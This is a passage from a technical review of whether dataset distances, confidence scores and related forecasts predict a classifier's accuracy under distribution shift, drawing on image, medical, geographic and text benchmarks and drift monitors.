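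*ODP Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting a classifier's accuracy on shifted data. It found the same gap between artificial and natural shifts, with most methods ranking performance well on artificial corruptions but generally failing on natural shifts. Success on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that a measure will work on real changes in data. Similarly, Blanchet and colleagues cite several studies in which methods built for distribution shift, including distributionally robust training, performed notably worse in real-world settings.

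### Where accuracy fails as a predictor

Miller and colleagues had already found an exception in a task where models detect tumours in tissue slides. The models were trained on slides from several hospitals and tested on slides from a new one. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Heavily altering the training images reduced it but didn't remove it.

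Two papers from 2025 argue that such cases are rarer in benchmarks than in the real world. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) study spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that work on the original data but mislead elsewhere. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a classifier's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the line, so they conclude that these benchmarks do not test what they are supposed to. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

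The other paper looks inside the benchmarks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for subsets on which more accurate models do worse:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the original data and record which shifted examples each one gets right.
2. Give every shifted example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent until the correlation between original accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples is as low as possible. A penalty keeps the subset close to a chosen size.
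3. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 across all the images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the total. For wildlife photographs, it fell from 0.89 on the full set to −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, many of them infrared or showing partly hidden animals. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples.

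Selecting a subset of the shifted data reweights it, and the subset's KL divergence from the full set is the logarithm of the ratio of the full set's size to the subset's size.

| Shifted data | Models | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower | KL divergence from the full shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.26 |
| Online comments | 710 | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.75 |
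| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.89 |
| Photographs from another collection | 4,200 | 800 of 2,656 | 1.20 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 1.31 |
| Wildlife photographs | 2,980 | 1,500 of 6,122 | 1.41 |
| Sketches of objects | 2,804 | 250 of 3,929 | 2.75 |

The chest X-ray figure is not much larger than the 0.22 for a spam filter whose mail goes from one-fifth spam to half. A moderate further change in the mix of patients could therefore reverse the ranking of models, and an engineer who had chosen the most accurate one would then have chosen badly. Reversing the ranking for the sketches would take a far more extreme change.

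These subsets are worst cases, like the shifts in the controlled experiments. The researchers confirmed them on new models but on the same images, so the results don't show how often a real hospital's patients would resemble these subsets. Wrong labels could also explain part of the effect, since a more accurate model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the near-zero correlation on the hardest examples rules out general difficulty, such as uniform label noise. But the labels could still be systematically wrong, for instance because two hospital systems describe the same finding differently.

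Label errors in the training data can also reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows in experiments on two image data sets that accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data can become almost inversely related when models memorise wrong labels and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the task. More training data can make this worse.

### Large pretrained models

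Pretraining on large general datasets could weaken either side of the argument, since the pretraining data may already contain something like the shift. Miller and colleagues found that the effect of pretraining varied by dataset. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line relating original to shifted accuracy as other networks on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but a different line on the wildlife photographs.

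Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them further on each task. On the subsets chosen to reverse the ranking, accuracy on the original data still rose with accuracy on the shifted data, with correlations from 0.62 on one collection of photographs to 1.00 on the tumour slides. The researchers do not take this as proof of robustness, because both data sets are new to models that were not trained on either, so neither is the "original" data in the usual sense. Some of these public images may also have been in the models' pretraining data.

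*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that large pretrained models do well on controlled data sets but often help little on real ones. Pretraining raised the average score of a ResNet-18 from 62.4% to 81.5% on the controlled data, but only from 53.9% to 61.6% on the real data. Results on artificial shifts therefore seem to overstate the benefit of pretraining too. Spurious correlations were much harder for the models than the other shifts, even when several of the others occurred together.

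### When the label for a given input changes

Most of this evidence concerns changes in the inputs. Taori and colleagues chose natural test sets whose labels people had reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would do about equally well before and after the shift. People classify ImageNet and ImageNetV2 with similar accuracy. With records about people, even an ideal classifier may not do equally well after a shift, because two workers with the same recorded age, job and education may earn different amounts in different states for reasons the records leave out. Conditional shift is probably more common in tables than in photographs.

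An analyst who has labels for both the original and the new data can estimate how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a changed mix of inputs. The analyst reweights the original examples until their mix of inputs matches the new data, then recomputes the error. If the error is 10% before reweighting, 12% after it and 20% on the new data, the changed mix of inputs explains 2 points of the rise and changed labels explain the other 8. This works only if the new inputs also occur in the original data.

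If much of the shift were a change in the labels given the inputs, accuracy and sensitivity would both be less reliable predictors. For example, suppose newsletters make up a tenth of all mail, and the share of them that readers mark as junk rises from 5% to 60%. Filter A lets every newsletter through, while filter B flags half of them at random. Both filters are wrong on 8% of other mail.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
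|---|---|---|
| Error on newsletters, before | 5% | 50% |
| Error on all mail, before | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| Error on newsletters, after | 60% | 50% |
| Error on all mail, after | 13.2% | 12.2% |

A is more accurate at first but less accurate afterwards. KL stability would also favour A if the mix of message types were the only thing that could shift, because B is much worse on newsletters than on other mail. But that calculation holds the labels within each type fixed, and the shift was in those labels.

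The messages themselves haven't changed, so the distance between inputs alone is zero under both measures, and A's rise of 5.5 points gives an infinite observed ratio. If the Wasserstein distance includes labels and changing a label has infinite transport cost, the distance is infinite and the ratio is zero. The KL divergence of 0.114 found earlier for inputs and labels together gives A a ratio of 0.16 per unit of √KL and B a ratio of zero. Only this last calculation gives a usable number, and it requires labels from the new mail.

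## Tests on real data: does the measured distance predict the drop in accuracy?

The tests in the preceding section compared many classifiers on the same shift. To find out whether the measured distance predicts the drop in accuracy, researchers instead apply one classifier to many shifted data sets and compare its change in accuracy on each with that data set's distance from the original data. If the ratio of lost accuracy to distance were about the same every time, an engineer could multiply it by the distance to a new batch of data and predict the loss there without any new labels. A hospital, for example, could estimate a model's accuracy on its own patients before a doctor had checked the model's answers.

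Most of these studies measure distance between features, the numbers that the layer before a network's output computes for each image. Two photographs of dogs can have similar features even if they differ in nearly every pixel. However, the scale of the features is arbitrary. Doubling every feature and halving the weights of the output layer leaves all predictions unchanged but doubles the Wasserstein distance between any two data sets. The ratio of accuracy drop to distance measured on one network therefore can't be carried over to another.

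### Distances between image features

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, used labelled images to make 3,000 artificial data sets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of everyday photographs. They pasted the objects onto new backgrounds and applied three random changes, such as rotation or altered brightness. The labels stayed valid, so Deng and Zheng could compute the classifier's true accuracy on each set.

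One study used the Fréchet distance, which adds the squared distance between the average features of two data sets to a term for the difference in their spread. It equals the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with those averages and spreads. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as distance grew.

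They then fitted a straight line to the artificial sets and used it to forecast accuracy on five real ones. They also report two other forecasts. One comes from a small neural network that received the averages and spreads of the features as well as the distance. The other is the share of images on which the classifier was more than 70% confident.

| Real test set | True accuracy | Distance alone | Neural network | Share of confident answers |
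|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 10.1% |
| Postal digits | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% | 43.6% |
| Pascal photographs | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Caltech photographs | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 90.2% |

The Caltech photographs show a clear object against a plain background, so they are easy to classify even though they lie far from the cluttered training images. The line therefore predicts too low an accuracy for them. The neural network did better because it could learn in which direction the features had moved. Counting confident answers worked best on the photographs but badly on the digits. On the photographs, its typical error rose from 1.5 to 7 points when the confidence threshold went from 70% to 90%.

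Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested whether such a line carries over from artificial shifts to natural ones. They used 12 types of ImageNet network and several distances, including the Fréchet distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (which compares the averages of many functions of the features), and how well a second classifier could learn to tell old images from new. For each distance, they fitted a line on artificially corrupted images and used it to forecast accuracy on other shifts.

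On new types of artificial corruption, predictions from the Fréchet distance were off by 3.9 percentage points on average, against 33 for assuming no drop. On natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames, the network's average confidence was off by 9.2 points and the best distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, by 10. Assuming no drop was off by 23 points, and predictions from the second classifier's success were hardly better. The observed ratio is thus fairly steady among shifts of one kind, but calibrating it on blurred and darkened images would give poor forecasts for sketches.

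Guillory and colleagues got the best predictions from a simpler quantity, the network's average confidence on the original images minus its average confidence on the new ones. The line they fitted to this difference had an average error of 5.0 points on natural shifts and 3.9 on artificial ones. On ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that a network had misclassified, it was off by 39 points, and every distance did worse.

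### Labelled data sets and countries

A distance that includes labels needs a measure of how far apart two labels are. In *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020) use the Wasserstein distance between the inputs that carry each label, so the label 4 might be closer to 9 than to 0. The cost of transporting a labelled example then combines its change of input and its change of label. To save computing time, they treat the inputs of each class as normally distributed, which can only lower the distance.

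They compared this distance with how much a network gained on one data set from earlier training on another. The two were strongly correlated across five sets of handwritten characters and clothing pictures, across altered versions of the same images, and across seven text collections. These results can help in finding useful training data, but they don't show how much accuracy a fixed classifier loses. The distance is the same for every classifier because, by design, it doesn't depend on the loss function or the type of classifier. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a faster approximation. The approximation's correlation with the performance gap in transfer learning was only 0.40, about the same as for the exact version.

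Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, come closest to the test described at the start. They trained a classifier in each country, applied it in every other country, and compared its accuracy there with that of a classifier trained locally. If the local classifier is right 80% of the time and the imported one 60%, the relative drop is 25%. Unlike a plain drop in accuracy, this comparison distinguishes between a classifier that transfers poorly and a country where the task is harder.

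They computed optimal transport distances between countries from features of the images or captions, from the output of GeoCLIP (a network that turns a longitude and latitude into features), and from distance on the globe. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation between each distance and the relative drop.

| Data | Image or caption features | Location features | Both | Distance on the globe |
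|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr photographs, 62 countries | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Flickr captions | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Satellite images, 25 countries | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Photographs of household objects, 19 countries | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell more at larger distances on all four datasets, but a linear fit to the feature distances explained 51% of the variation in the drop for the Flickr photographs and only 14% to 19% for the other three. For the captions and satellite images, knowing where the data came from helped more in predicting the drop than the data themselves. Some of the scatter may come from the calculation. Zhang and colleagues divided the transport costs for each pair of countries by the largest cost for that pair, so distances for different pairs are not quite in the same units.

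The distances were useful for choosing training data. When limited to 2,000 training examples, classifiers for China, Brazil and the United States did better with data from the closest countries than with data from randomly chosen ones. The closest countries to Brazil, measured with location features, included Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal.

A smaller test had a similar result. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) reports on classifiers that predict whether a chemical causes cancer, trained on one of four groups of rodents and tested on another. The Wasserstein distance between the training and test groups had a correlation of 0.73 with the test loss. Four groups allow only 12 train-test pairs, and each group appears in half of them, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent tests would give.

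### Text

Language researchers have correlated distance with accuracy for longer. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 measures across 130 pairs of domains and three tasks, including sentiment analysis. Measures computed on a language model's representations of words in context predicted the drop in accuracy best, though older measures based on word frequencies were still reliable.

Later results were less encouraging. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is always finite. For fine-tuned models, its correlation with the drop from the original accuracy was 0.43 on sentiment analysis, but 0.02 on judging whether one sentence follows from another and −0.02 on answering questions. On five of the seven tasks, the drop depended mostly on how much harder the new domain was in itself, with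 correlations from 0.86 to 0.98. Correcting for difficulty, by measuring the shortfall against a model trained on the new domain, raised the correlation with divergence to 0.73 for sentiment analysis, but only to 0.16 for sentence inference and 0.02 for question answering.

### What a distance leaves out

In the two-class example, the classes are centred at +1 and −1. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of the input and assigns "plus" its true probability at each input. The table shows three shifts that each move both classes by 0.2, with the order-1 Wasserstein distance computed from the inputs alone, as it would have to be without labels.

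| Shift | Distance between inputs | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in average confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes towards the boundary | 0.126 | −5.3 | −2.0 |
| Both classes away from the boundary | 0.146 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| Both classes to the right | 0.200 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Accuracy hardly changes at the longest distance and drops most at the shortest. The change in confidence has the right sign in the first two rows because confidence depends on where the inputs lie relative to the boundary. It understates both changes in accuracy by half or more because the classifier still uses the old probabilities, although the classes now overlap more or less than before. This is a reason to fit a line to the difference of confidences, as Guillory and colleagues do, instead of using the difference directly.

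A distance between inputs is also the same for every classifier, although classifiers rely on different features. Measuring the distance in the classifier's own feature space helps with this, but it still does not show the direction of the shift. Neither distance nor confidence changes when the same inputs get different labels, as when readers began to mark the newsletters as junk. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier proofs that accuracy cannot be forecast without labels unless one assumes something about the new data, because the new examples could have any labels. Every method below relies on such an assumption and fails when it does not hold.

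### Forecasts from the classifier's own answers

Using average confidence to predict accuracy assumes that the two still match after the shift. Lu and colleagues show why the predicted accuracy tends to be too high. They represent each answer as a list of probabilities, one per label, and each label as a list with a 1 in one place and 0s elsewhere. One minus the average confidence is then the Wasserstein distance from the answers to the nearest possible set of labels, which are the classifier's own guesses, and the true labels may be farther away.

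Confidence Optimal Transport forecasts a classifier's error as the Wasserstein distance between its predicted probabilities on the new data and the labels of the original data. These labels are a more plausible reference than the classifier's own predicted labels. Suppose half the patients in the original data were ill, and a new scanner makes the classifier give every patient a 0.9 probability of being healthy. Average confidence, which relies on the predicted labels, forecasts an error of 10%. If half the new patients are ill too, the true error is 50%. Confidence Optimal Transport must match half of the predictions to "ill", at a distance of 0.9 each, and half to "healthy", at 0.1 each, so it forecasts 50%.

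A second version reduces the influence of a few matches with very high transport cost. It sets a cost threshold so that the share of original examples above it equals the known error rate, then uses the share of new examples above it as the forecast error rate. An older method, thresholded confidence, sets the threshold on confidence instead of cost. The table shows how far off each forecast was on average, in percentage points.

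| Shifted data | Average confidence | Disagreement between two networks | Thresholded confidence | Optimal transport | Optimal transport with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 9.1 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Objects of unseen subtypes | 31.4 | 23.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 9.4 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
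| Product reviews, new writers | 2.6 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 8.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

Optimal transport never did worse than average confidence, and the version with a threshold was best on the first three rows. On the online comments, the mix of labels had changed, which breaks the method's assumption, and the method forecast too much error. In an extreme case, the spam filter is trained on mail that is one-fifth spam, then gets mail that is half spam and labels all of it correctly with full confidence. The method forecasts an error of 30%, although the true error is zero.

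Newer methods don't always give better estimates. *ALSA* (2025) estimates accuracy from the network's raw scores, before they become probabilities. On a new CIFAR-10 test set, one version's estimate was off by 0.6 points, compared with 4.6 for thresholded confidence. On artificially corrupted images, that version was off by 5.1 points and thresholded confidence by 2.3.

Accuracy estimates are still weakest when the mix of labels changes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes tests on data that contain only the two rarest classes. In those tests, on one group of natural shifts, estimates from thresholded confidence were off by 36 points on average, and by 27 when each class was treated separately. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes this weakness to drawing all the evidence from the model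 under test, whose predictions the shift has already biased, and proposes adding guidance from a large pretrained model.

### When the forecast ranks classifiers backwards

*ODP Bench* tests whether a method can correctly rank many classifiers by their accuracy on one shifted data set. A distance between the raw inputs can't do this, since it is the same for every classifier. The benchmark has 1,444 classifiers, 29 shifted data sets and 10 methods. The table gives rank correlations between forecast and true accuracy for five of the methods. "Agreement" is based on how often classifiers give the same answer, and "dispersion" on how far apart the predicted classes lie in feature space.

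| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Optimal transport | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 0.78 |
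| Online comments | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.82 | −0.35 | −0.85 |
| Waterbirds photographed on land | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 | −0.96 | 0.48 |

A strongly negative correlation is worse than none, because someone who relied on the forecast would choose one of the worst classifiers. The researchers suspect that overconfidence is the cause. For instance, when nearly all blond people in the training data are women, networks learn to call blond men "not blond" with high confidence. When the researchers tested thresholded confidence, difference of confidences and agreement on single categories of another image collection, where the networks did not rely on such a shortcut, all three ranked the classifiers well.

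The −0.96 for optimal transport follows from how the method forecasts accuracy. The further a network's mix of answers is from the mix of labels in the original data, the lower the forecast. Every image in that test set shows a waterbird. If waterbirds made up a fifth of the original data, a network that recognises 90% of the new birds would get a forecast of 30% accuracy, while one that recognises only 40% would get a forecast of 80%. Among networks that recognise more than a fifth of the birds, better ones therefore get lower forecasts.

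Some of the high correlations in this literature also come from ranking only classifiers of the same design, as several earlier papers did. This gives correlations above 0.95, but it is an easier test than ranking a mix of designs, as *ODP Bench* does. *ODP Bench* also found that accuracy forecasts were usually worse for larger networks. It warns against judging a forecasting method by R², the share of variation that a straight line explains, because one method had an R² of 0.88 while ranking the classifiers almost exactly backwards.

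### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can forecast a classifier's accuracy by reading the same texts. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* on offensive tweets from 15 American cities and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. The language model sees examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers, then predicts for each new text whether the classifier will be right. The classifier's predicted accuracy is the share of texts it is expected to get right.

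These forecasts ranked cities and categories more consistently than a drift score based on sentence embeddings. Rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed a lot between domains, and when the second model predicted mistakes where the classifier made them. Rammouz and colleagues simulated larger differences in accuracy by adding errors at random, and the rankings improved gradually. A forecast can therefore rank domains well on a benchmark where accuracy is very low in a few of them, but be of little use for choosing between domains with similar accuracy.

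How well a language model's confidence predicts its performance depends on the model. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studied predictions from tabular data, with no training examples. GPT-4o's average confidence on unlabelled rows tracked its performance on each task, but the correlation was much weaker for the other models. Consistency was a better predictor in *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025), which measures the ratio of texts a model labels consistently to texts it labels inconsistently. This ratio had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4o mini. Choosing a model by the ratio alone gave the best one in 60% of cases, and in the rest the chosen model was not much worse.

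Distances between texts can also miss shifts that reduce accuracy. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers shifts in information that is missing from the text or lost in the model's representation of it. For example, reviewers in two countries might use star ratings differently, but their reviews might not mention the country. A distance computed on the representations can then be near zero while accuracy falls. The paper assumes how strong the missing variables' effect is and computes the worst accuracy possible under that assumption, which again gives a bound rather than a prediction.

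### Alarms for classifiers in use

A drift monitor compares each new batch of data with a reference batch and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. *Suitability Filter* (2025), on evaluating classifiers after deployment, compares two samples with a statistical hypothesis test. Such a test limits how often an alarm sounds when nothing has changed, but not how often one sounds for a harmless change. With enough data, it will detect almost any change.

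In the two-class example, suppose a monitor tracks the average input, which is 0 on the original data. When both classes move 0.2 to the right, the average moves to 0.2. With 1,000 inputs this is a change of 4.5 standard errors, enough to trigger an alarm, although accuracy has dropped by only half a point. When both classes move towards the boundary instead, the average stays at 0, so the monitor doesn't detect the 5.3-point drop in accuracy. Tracking the spread of the inputs would detect that shift, but would also trigger an alarm when the classes moved apart and accuracy improved.

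The number of home visits changed a lot after 2015, so a monitor on it would have raised an alarm for all three health-survey classifiers in the preceding section. The distance was the same for all three, but only LightGBM's accuracy fell substantially, so two of the alarms would have been false.

The studies above tested forecasts on finished data sets, not on classifiers in daily use, so they don't give alarm rates directly. A rough conversion assumes that the distance and the drop in accuracy are jointly normal, that a monitor raises an alarm for the 20% of batches with the largest distances, and that a failure is a drop among the largest 20%. With a correlation of 0.7, about what Zhang and colleagues found for Flickr photographs, the monitor catches 56% of the failures, and 44% of its alarms are false. With a correlation of 0.4, as with the captions, it catches 38%, compared with 20%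 for random alarms.

Medical images are among the harder cases. Of the 29 data sets in *ODP Bench*, the chest X-rays had the lowest average correlation, at −0.25. Dispersion ranked the classifiers correctly on both the X-rays and the tumour slides, but a hospital couldn't have known in advance to choose it, and it was the worst of the nine methods tested on online comments. On the tumour slides, the forecasts that Lu and colleagues tested were off by 5 to 10 points on average, so a hospital can't rely on them to detect a drop of 5 points.

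Where it is feasible, labelling a small random sample of new cases may be the better way to monitor accuracy. For a classifier that is right 85% of the time, 200 labelled cases give an estimate of accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The estimate holds under any kind of shift, including a change in the labels themselves. However, labelling can be slow, since a pathologist has to read the slides, and the true label for some predictions, such as whether a patient will relapse, may not be known for years. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* gives rare diseases as a case where there may be too little data to train a new model, so the choice is between using an existing one and using none.
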